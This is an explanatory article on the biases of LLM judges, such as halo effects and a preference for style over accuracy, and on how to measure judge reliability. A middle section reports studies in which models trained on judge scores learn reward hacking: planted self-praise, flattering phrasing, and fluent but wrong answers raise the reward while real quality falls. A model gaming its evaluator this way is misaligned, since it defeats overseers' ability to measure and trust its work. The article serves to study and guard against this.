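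Evaluators often ask for separate grades for accuracy, helpfulness, coherence and style. Separate grades help only if they measure different things. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which people rating others let an overall impression influence every grade. An LLM judge with the same bias would give an attractively written answer a higher grade for accuracy too.

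### Wrong facts against bad grammar

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) reports an early test of these trade-offs. For each of 40 general questions, GPT-4 wrote a correct answer and others with factual errors of varying severity, spelling mistakes, or bad grammar. It wrote each kind in about 100 words and again in about 50. Some of the factual errors were glaring. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

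GPT-4, Claude-1 and 20 people with at least a master's degree then compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. These are the ratings for the long answers and for the short correct ones:

| Answer | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1482 | 1320 | 1162 |
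| One minor factual error | 1415 | 1265 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1206 | 1182 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 861 | 979 | 892 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1213 | 1126 | 1138 |
| Correct, in bad grammar | 771 | 904 | 1108 |
| Correct but short | 1096 | 1052 | 1029 |

Both models rated answers with major factual errors above correct answers with bad grammar, while the experts clearly preferred the correct answers. Both models also rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, while the experts rated the two about the same. The order of the ratings matters more than the size of the gaps, because the experts made only 200 comparisons, too few for their ratings to move far from the starting value of 1,000.

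The judges' prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail as criteria. The last criterion may explain why the models favoured long answers, but the prompt included no instruction to penalise grammatical errors. GPT-4 sometimes preferred an answer with major factual errors to a short correct one, even though it had noticed the errors.

The ungrammatical answers were supposed to contain at least five serious language mistakes in 100 words, so some were hard to read, and milder mistakes might have lowered the ratings less. The 377 crowd workers Wu and Aji hired shared the models' preferences. They rated the answers with major errors (1025) slightly above the ungrammatical ones (1015) and well above the short correct ones (970). A judge that imitates ordinary readers' votes could pick up the same priorities.

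### Five criteria and one verdict

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to infer the weights that judges give to different criteria. They rewrote the Arena-Hard prompt so that the judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The prompt didn't say how much each criterion should count. The team then calculated how closely the models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over four judges:

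| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges implicitly favour style and completeness, but a criterion's correlation with the overall score doesn't show how much weight the judge gives it. If the better models write well, answer fully and also make fewer mistakes, all three criteria will correlate with the overall score, whichever one the judge bases it on.

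The top figure looks odd given how the prompt defined style. The judge was instructed to reward varied, conversational prose and to mark down long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. Yet the model with the highest overall score, and so presumably the highest style score, wrote formulaically. One of its answers opens with "What a fantastic idea!", has five headed sections made up mostly of lists, and ends by wishing the user good luck. The judges' style grades probably reflected their overall impression more than the definition, which is consistent with a halo effect.

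A second experiment is better evidence about weights, because it changed the answers themselves. The team planted one kind of flaw at a time in the top model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

| Change to the answers | Loss in overall score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text condensed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

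These changes differ greatly in size. The sarcastic rewrite was meant to be as rude and jeering as possible, and it affected nearly every sentence. Condensing removed tips and explanations, so the condensed answer may deserve some of its loss. The factual edit could be a single line in a long answer, such as advice not to normalise some data when the original advised normalising it. But a user who follows that wrong advice ends up with inconsistent data, while a user who gets the sarcastic answer can still build the program. As a measure of usefulness, a 13% loss for the factual error against 96% for the sarcasm is hard to defend.

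### Judge scores and SOS-Bench

Feuer and colleagues also checked whether models that judges rate highly do well on tests with known answers. They built SOS-Bench for this purpose, combining 152,380 questions from 19 existing benchmarks. The knowledge part includes science, maths, programming and reasoning. The instruction-following part checks whether a response obeys explicit requests, and the safety part covers dangerous requests, toxic text and social bias. About 85% of the questions concern safety, and only 740 test instruction following.

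The table shows six small models that started from the same Llama model. Their names refer to their training data, and "plus" marks the versions that were then trained further on preferences.

| Model | Judge's score | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie plus | 40.8 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| Magpie | 18.0 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 |
| UltraChat plus | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 |
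| Tulu plus | 12.4 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| Tulu | 4.3 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 |

The model the judge rated highest came second to last on both knowledge and instruction following. The model it rated lowest had the most knowledge and came second on the other two measures. Feuer and colleagues say that judge preferences "do not correlate" with these abilities. They report no overall correlation coefficient, and one calculated from six closely related models would be imprecise.

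They also compared leaderboard scores for eight leading models. LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers, correlated at 0.94 with each other. Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, correlated at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. The human votes in Chatbot Arena correlated at 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM, so people's preferences also diverge from the tests, though apparently less than the judge's do. All of these figures are rough because they are based on only eight models.

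Despite this mismatch, the judge may have been right about the answers it read. A model that knows less may explain itself better, and someone planning a project may be happier with it. Tests that check only the final answer don't measure either. But developers had been using judge scores as evidence that their models reasoned better or did less harm, and these results don't support that use.

### How much of the verdict the criteria explain

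The same benchmark and nearly the same prompt appear in Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, which introduces two diagnostics for judges that grade several criteria. The first asks how well the judge's own criterion grades predict its overall verdict. The researchers fit a formula that multiplies each criterion grade $f_j$ by a weight $\beta_j$:

$$\hat{o} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j f_j$$

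They then compare its predictions $\hat{o}$ with the judge's actual verdicts $o$, whose average is $\bar{o}$:

$$\text{unexplained share} = \frac{\sum (o - \hat{o})^2}{\sum (o - \bar{o})^2}$$

They also try a more flexible formula, with squares and products of the grades, and keep whichever fits better. Here is an invented set of grades:

| Answer | Accuracy | Style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 5 |
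| B | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 1 |

A and B have the same criterion grades, so any formula based on those grades has to predict the same verdict for both. The best prediction is 4 for A and B, and 2 for C and D. Each prediction misses by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. The squared distances of the verdicts from their average of 3 add up to 8. The unexplained share is 4/8, so half of the variation in the verdicts comes from something the two criteria don't capture.

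On Arena-Hard, the unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was 52% for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, with reasoning switched on and about 60% without. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71% with reasoning and between 87% and 91% without.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* treats these figures as evidence that judges depart from their rubric, but the judge's prompt may explain part of them. The judge was instructed to consider how much each criterion should count for the task at hand. A judge that followed this instruction would give more weight to style for a poem and to correctness for a calculation, and a formula that uses the same weights for every task can't capture that variation.

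Another problem is that the program that extracted DeepSeek's criterion grades failed on 8% to 40% of them, depending on the set-up, and entered "no preference" instead. These artificial ties weaken the link between the criteria and the verdict. It's unclear how much of DeepSeek's unexplained share would remain after allowing for both problems.

When the team converted GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into Elo-style scores for whole models, the unexplained share fell to 0.0%. They argue that this conversion hides real uncertainty. Some of the improvement is legitimate, because random deviations cancel out over 500 prompts. The earlier study's 0.999 for style also came from scores for whole models, which helps explain why it was so high. The criteria can fit such scores almost perfectly even if they explain single verdicts poorly.

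### Whether the criteria measure different things

A low unexplained share doesn't show that a judge grades well. If a judge gave every criterion the same score based on one general impression, the criterion scores would completely explain its overall grade. The second diagnostic therefore measures how strongly the criterion scores correlate with each other.

Take the tidy wrong answer and the scruffy right answer to the bookshop problem, and add a tidy right one and a scruffy wrong one. Two imaginary judges grade all four:

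| Answer | Judge 1, accuracy | Judge 1, style | Judge 2, accuracy | Judge 2, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy and right | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tidy but wrong | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Scruffy but right | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Scruffy and wrong | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The correlation between accuracy and style grades is 0 for Judge 1 and 0.95 for Judge 2. Judge 2 takes off a point each time the total is wrong, but its accuracy grades mostly reflect style, so it still rates the tidy wrong answer as more accurate than the scruffy right one.

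In one of the Arena-Hard set-ups, the average correlation across four judges was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Some of this correlation is probably real, because the models being judged ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, whose answers were presumably better in almost every respect. High correlations are clear evidence of a halo effect only when the qualities vary independently, as they do in the bookshop example.

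The criteria look somewhat more distinct in an analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments in Feuer and colleagues' earlier paper. The analysis looked for a few underlying factors that could account for the five grades. Correctness, completeness and style all correlated strongly with one factor (loadings of about 0.8). Correctness also correlated with a second factor (0.57), so the judge graded it partly independently. Safety was almost unrelated to any of the factors.

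### Evidence that substance counts too

Judges seem to respond to depth as well as length. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when a prompt promises an outcome they prefer. For comparison, they also simply urged the models to make an effort. A panel of three LLM judges preferred the essays written with this encouragement 84% of the time.

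To find out what had changed, Zhou and Ackerman counted words and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare the essays for argument depth and rhetorical coherence without knowing which was which. The panel tended to prefer essays that were longer (an association of 0.20, where 0 means no relationship), deeper (0.12) and more coherent (0.13).

The overall grade was more strongly associated with substance than with length when the essays differed only in the outcome the prompt had promised, which had no reliable effect on their quality. The association was 0.24 for argument depth and 0.18 for word count. For reports on technical incidents, it was 0.33 for concrete action items and 0.27 for word count.

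These numbers don't show whether depth or length matters more. The first figure for depth has a wide 95% interval (0.02 to 0.22) because Gemini coded at most 120 pairs per task. Each association was measured separately, so deeper essays may have won partly because they were longer. And a language model graded the depth, so those grades may also reflect a halo effect. The results are still evidence against the view that judges respond only to form.

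### One call or several

If halo arises because the judge fills in all the grades at once, asking for each one separately should reduce it. Wu and Aji tried both methods with GPT-4, asking about accuracy, helpfulness and language either in one request or in three. These are some of the Elo ratings for accuracy:

| Answer | Asked together | Asked separately |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but short | 1146 | 1158 |
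| One minor factual error | 1221 | 1120 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1054 | 993 |
| Correct, in bad grammar | 911 | 1018 |

With a single request, GPT-4 rated the answers whose only fault was their grammar as less accurate than answers with several factual errors. With separate requests, it rated the ungrammatical answers as more accurate, but by only 25 points. The short correct answers also moved ahead of the longer ones with a minor error.

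Separate requests didn't remove the halo effect, however. When GPT-4 graded only language, the correct answers got 1415 and the answers with major factual errors got 995, although neither kind had planted language mistakes. The language criterion included coherence and tone, so advice to practise Floga might reasonably lose some points, but a gap of 420 is very large. A judge that grades one criterion still reads the whole answer, so the answer's other qualities can influence the grade.

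*When Judgment Becomes Noise* reports that grading each criterion in a separate call changed the scores greatly but left the ranking of models mostly the same. Separate calls are therefore more useful for finding what is wrong with an answer than for ranking models.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two methods using three fast, cheap judges from 2026 on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a text and a criterion. The study's main conclusions were the same with either method. One was that judges tend to make the same mistakes. On all seven sets of texts with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. A shared halo could produce this pattern, but so could inconsistent human labels, or judges that are all stricter or all more lenient than the human labelers. Separate calls need many more requests, but the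 cost rises by much less than the number of requests.

### What a checklist shows and what it misses

With yes-or-no checklists such as HealthBench's, a program adds up the points instead of the judge choosing an overall grade. The weights are therefore public, and the criteria explain the score completely. If a response scores 0.45, the model's developer can see which advice was missing and whether the response made a dangerous claim.

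People can also check each decision. On a HealthBench set of this kind, Rao and Callison-Burch found that the three judges matched the majority of human raters on 70% to 80% of the criteria. That still leaves many wrong decisions, and they won't cancel out in the total if most of them err in the same direction.

The halo effect can still influence checklist scores when the criteria are vague. A judge that favors a response overall may accept with little evidence that it "explains the risks clearly". A criterion like "tells the user to call an ambulance" is less vulnerable because the judge only has to check whether the response includes that instruction.

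Checklists are worse at capturing how the parts of a response fit together. Suppose a parent describes a baby with a high fever who is hard to wake. One response begins by telling the parent to get emergency help now. Another gives eight paragraphs on fluids and room temperature before it says the same thing. Both get the same points for the criterion "advises emergency care", but the second could delay treatment.

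A checklist also can't reward a useful point that its writers didn't think of. It can favour long responses, because each extra piece of advice might meet another criterion and won't lower the score unless it triggers a negative one. The writers could add a criterion for focus, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give it relative to completeness.

Using an overall grade alongside the checklist could catch some of these problems, though it would bring back the hidden weights. The two are probably most useful when their results conflict, because the evaluator can then see which responses a person should read.

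### Directions inside the judge

*Inside the Unfair Judge* looks for the source of these biases inside the models. The team first measured how seven judges' scores changed when it added surface cues to answers without changing their content. All seven reacted more to negative cues than to positive ones. On a ten-point scale, negative cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 points with GPT-4.1 and 0.85 with Llama 3.1 8B, while positive cues raised them by only 0.02 and 0.24.

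The team then examined the activations of three of the judges, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes a text. The team recorded them for an original answer and for the same answer with a cue, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. For each kind of cue, they used cases where it had clearly changed the score to estimate the typical difference between the two sets of activations. This difference is a direction $v$ in the space of activations.

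To test whether the direction affects the score, they changed the activations $h$ at one layer while the judge was grading:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With a positive $\alpha$, the judge scored a clean answer as if it contained the negative cue. With a negative $\alpha$, it scored an answer containing the cue almost as if the cue weren't there. Random directions of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. Changing the activations along the cue directions is therefore enough to move the score, but the team acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that the cues normally work through those directions alone.

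Swapping in the direction for a different bias moved scores 2 to 2.5 times less than the right direction did, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one. The biases seem to be partly separate and partly shared. The shared part could be a general impression that an answer is bad, which would be a plausible mechanism for the halo effect. The study can't confirm this because it didn't plant factual errors to test whether accuracy has its own direction.

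The directions also help predict when a judge will make a mistake. On three benchmarks that the team hadn't used to find them, a simple predictor based on the activations could distinguish scores that a cue had lowered from fair ones. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model given only the text. Evaluators could use such a predictor to flag suspicious grades, but only with judges whose activations they can read, which rules out most commercial models.

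## What happens when models are trained to please a judge

A judge's wrong grade changes what a model writes next if developers use the grades to train it, but not if an evaluator uses them only to compare finished models.

### The training loop

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight.
2. The judge scores each answer, and the score becomes the answer's reward.
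3. A program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. Training adjusts the model slightly, so that it becomes more likely to write answers like the above-average ones and less likely to write answers like the rest.

GRPO, a widely used version, calculates the size of the push for answer $i$ from its reward $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

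Suppose four of the eight answers score 7 and the other four score 4. The mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so $A$ is +1 for the better answers and −1 for the worse ones.

Now suppose all eight answers deserve a 7, but the judge adds 0.1 points to the four that end with a friendly remark. The mean is 7.05, the standard deviation is 0.05, and $A$ is again +1 for the higher-scoring answers and −1 for the others. The 0.1-point bonus for a friendly remark therefore affects training as strongly as the three-point difference in quality did.

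In a one-off evaluation, this bias could raise a model's average score by at most 0.1 points. In training, however, it repeatedly pushes the model in the same direction, while random grading errors tend to cancel out. Real differences in quality dilute the effect by increasing the standard deviation of the scores, so the bias matters most when the answers would otherwise score about the same.

A judge can also saturate. If all eight answers to a prompt get a 10, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the judge on that prompt. In one late stage of training in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, though other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, could still separate them. Using the judge's expected score instead of a whole number restores some of the signal, but among answers near the top, much of that signal may be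 a surface preference.

### Planting a preference

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting a preference. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on rubric scores from a judge and added a 0.5 bonus whenever an answer had a certain feature. The features were particular words, a fixed layout, well-wishing phrases and self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see whether the answers were improving.

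In six of the eight runs, the feature became more common in the model's answers and the total reward kept rising, while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. In the other two runs, the model never learned to use the feature, possibly because its answers contained it too rarely.

Without any bonus, training on HealthBench raised the model's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. With a bonus for particular words or for well-wishing, it rose only slightly above 42.8.

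A bonus of 0.5 is sizable, since the rubric score seems to run from 0 to 1. Increasing the bonus mainly made the model discover the feature sooner. In the fixed-layout run, the feature still took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

How soon the hacking began also depended on whether the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Well-wishing tended to appear in good medical answers, and the hacking began at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the hacking didn't begin until step 460. If this holds generally, models will first learn the surface features that are hardest to tell apart from quality.

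A second judge's scores may not reveal the damage. After training on instruction-following prompts with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on a test of following explicit instructions, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus. Yet the Arena-Hard judge gave the model trained with the bonus a score of 10.5, higher than the 8.5 it gave the model trained without one.

### Hedged wording in preference data

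A judge can also rate a large collection of answers before training starts. Developers then train a model to write more like the higher-rated answer in each pair. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) examined one such dataset, in which GPT-4V had rated answers to questions about images. Among pairs whose lengths differed by at most 15%, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be", as the rejected ones.

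The preferred answers might have been hedged because the images were unclear, so the ratio alone doesn't prove a bias. But when the team labelled pairs from the same dataset with a method that measures how well the image supports the text, the ratio was only 1.02. They also added hedges and some filler to 96 answers without changing what the answers claimed about the image. Three judges from 2026 scored the altered answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher on average, though the filler may account for part of this.

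Training on GPT-4V's preferences made LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that answers questions about images, produce 2.3 times as many hedges. These are raw counts, so longer answers could explain some of the rise, but the share of answers with at least one hedge also rose from 79% to 98% on one benchmark.

In the peer-review experiment described earlier, judges marked hedged papers down. The task may explain the difference. A judge checking an image description for invented objects has less to object to when the answer says only that something "appears to be" there, while a reviewer may read the same words as a sign of a weak result. A model trained by a judge could therefore become more cautious or more confident, depending on what the judge was grading.

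### Judges that reason

A judge that reasons before it scores should be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge. It graded about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those grades, then used these judges to train three chat models. Finally, gpt-oss-120b graded the chat models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

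All the chat models trained with judges that didn't reason ended up hacking the reward. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold-standard scores eventually fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, didn't prevent the fall.

The gold-standard scores kept rising with reasoning judges. The next table compares some of the judges. Its middle column gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

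| Training judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Trained models' gold-standard scores at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gold-standard rubrics | 0.90 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 0.86 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold standard | 0.89 | High |
| 8B, reasoning not copied | 0.86 | Low |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted how a judge would perform in training. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table and still led to reward hacking. A fixed set can't contain the answers a model will write after hundreds of steps of training to raise its score.

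The high scores in the table were also misleading. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the outputs did not do the task. Both that judge and gpt-oss-120b had given this model high scores. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to catch such outputs didn't work.

The model also fooled a judge that had no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 chose its outputs over Gemini 2.0 Flash's 89.6% of the time. That put an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored only 39.1%, but a version trained with pairwise comparisons reached 86.2%, even with a statistical adjustment for style.

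Reasoning judges didn't stop the hacking here, but they seem to have steered it toward weaknesses that several judges share. This may be because a small judge copies the gold standard's blind spots along with its reasoning, which would explain why the 8B judge that hadn't copied the reasoning gave a different result. The outcome isn't inevitable, since the two chat models not based on Llama did much worse on Arena-Hard. But a high score from a second LLM judge is weak evidence that training worked, unless someone also reads the outputs.

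### The judge's ability or its lead

A judge might be easy to hack because it grades badly, or because it isn't far enough ahead of the model it is training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations with 12 pairings of judge and model on primary-school maths problems. The judges saw no reference answer and said only whether the solution was correct, without reasoning. These are the results for the smaller of the two models, which had 0.5 billion parameters, on new problems before training and after 150 steps:

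| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

Most of the outputs that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with a mistake in them. One correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31. The strongest judge, Qwen2.5 7B, accepted it.

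Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training were hacked less deeply (correlation −0.69 across the 12 pairings). The judge's lead over the model was more weakly correlated with the depth of hacking (−0.30), and that could easily be chance. How soon hacking began fit this pattern in a comparison that Wang had chosen in advance. A 3B judge had a bigger lead over the 0.5B model than a 7B judge had over the 1.5B model, but the 0.5B model began hacking 3.5 times sooner.

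Twelve pairings are too few to formally separate the two explanations. Only one of the judges was smaller than the model it trained, so the study also provides little evidence about weak judges supervising strong models. And the small model might not have improved under any reward. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the 1.5B model gained 5.4 points, but the 0.5B model's gain of 2.2 points was within the range of chance.

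### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Better judges also help when the reward comes from a checklist. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the judge newly counted as satisfied. With the weaker judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% at the start to 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

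But accurate grading didn't make the answers better overall. With the rubric, the panel preferred the answers from the model trained by the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

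LLM judges, not people, compared these answers, and they may have been too hard on the longer ones, since recent LLM judges tend to penalise padding. The harm varies by task. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medical consultations, where rubric coverage rose by 5 points while appropriateness fell by 28. But in dialogue and writing, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model.

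### When the gains are real

Training on a judge's scores can make a model better even by standards the judge doesn't control. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style maths, with a weaker model as the judge. Measured against an answer key, the trained model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's own 66.7% and peaked at 72.6%. Using the answer key directly for rewards raised it to 77.3%. Training on the judge's scores therefore achieved a good part of the possible gain, even though the model soon became better at maths than the judge.

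After the peak, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop training. When the team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning, reward hacking happened faster. When they also trained the model to criticise its own solutions for the judge, peak accuracy rose to 74.7% and didn't collapse afterwards.

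Gains from training on a judge's scores can carry over to a different kind of test. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models trained on a judge's rubric scores also did better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A judge's bias toward long or polished prose can't directly raise scores on a multiple-choice test.

The best evidence from human evaluators is in Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 30B Qwen model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. For each research goal, the judge had a rubric taken from a published paper on the topic. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals and preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were judging how useful they looked.

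To guard against reward hacking, the team penalised plans of more than 750 words and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, to check progress. Sonnet 4's scores began to diverge from the training judge's at about step 120, so the team used the version of the trained model from step 100.

Even so, the experts found the trained model's plans more feasible than the original model's only 36.4% of the time, because the new plans were more complicated. The training judge did not detect this problem and rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as getting worse.

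## How to check whether a particular judge tracks competence

A judge that accurately grades exam answers may still pass a legal draft that cites nonexistent laws. Published results are only a rough guide, so anyone who relies on a judge should test it on the kind of answers it will grade. The usual test is to have experts grade a sample and count how often the judge agrees with them. That is a sensible start, but two judges can agree with the experts equally often for very different reasons.

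### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose experts pass 90 of 100 answers and the judge passes all 100. They agree on 90 answers, so raw agreement is 90%, although the judge hasn't distinguished anything. Cohen's kappa, which Krumdick and colleagues used on the finance questions, exposes this. To get the agreement expected by chance, we multiply the two pass rates, multiply the two fail rates, and add the results:

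$$p_e = 1.0 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1 = 0.9 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.9 - 0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 0$$

A second judge might pass 90 answers, 85 of which the experts also passed. It would agree with them on 85 passes and 5 fails, so its raw agreement would also be 90%. But chance agreement would now be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa would be 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are good. A judge that correctly labels 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are good, but only 0.43 if 95% are. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

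For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 34 to 41 points lower. Chance explains only part of that gap, because kappa also includes the comparisons that people called a tie, which raw agreement leaves out. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. If chance agreement is about a third, as Norman and colleagues assume, that kappa corresponds to 67% agreement with ties counted, so roughly half of its 34-point gap comes from ties.

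The choice of human labels matters more than the choice of statistic. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench records which answer is correct. Here are the kappas for five of the judges:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

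The five judges score almost the same on MT-Bench, where OpenAI's models barely improve over two years. Someone choosing by the MT-Bench column might pick Llama over GPT-5.4, although Llama came 20th out of 21 at recognising correct answers. The newer models might do even better in practice, because the team switched off or limited their reasoning during testing.

Repeatability is even weaker evidence that a judge tracks competence, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Of the judges tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability, at 0.992 out of 1, but also the strongest position bias. One position won about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

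*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reached the opposite result on repeatability, finding judges' scores "almost arbitrary in the worst case". The difference may come partly from temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. Norman and colleagues used a temperature of zero, and they cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at zero but as little as 70% at one.

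A low position bias score can also mislead. MiniMax M2.7 scored only 0.02 but changed 18% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. As with Soumik's score, preferences in opposite directions had largely cancelled out, so an evaluator should count the changed verdicts as well.

### Severity

Correlation with human marks doesn't measure severity, a judge's constant tendency to grade lower or higher than a human standard. If a judge scores every essay exactly 200 points below the human mark, its marks still correlate perfectly with the human ones. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), who tested language models on physics exams, essays and plots, point out that a marker can also match the spread of human marks and still rank the answers badly.

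Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured severity in 12 judges on 2,377 essays, after writing down the hypotheses and tests in advance. The main set was 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam marked from 0 to 1,000. The rest were in English. Each judge marked every essay three times. These are six of the judges on the ENEM essays:

| Judge | Average difference from human marks | Correlation with human marks |
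|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

All 12 correlations fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. On the English essays, the two trained people who marked each set differed by at most 1% of the scale on average, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but even on a fairer measure of spread, the judges varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

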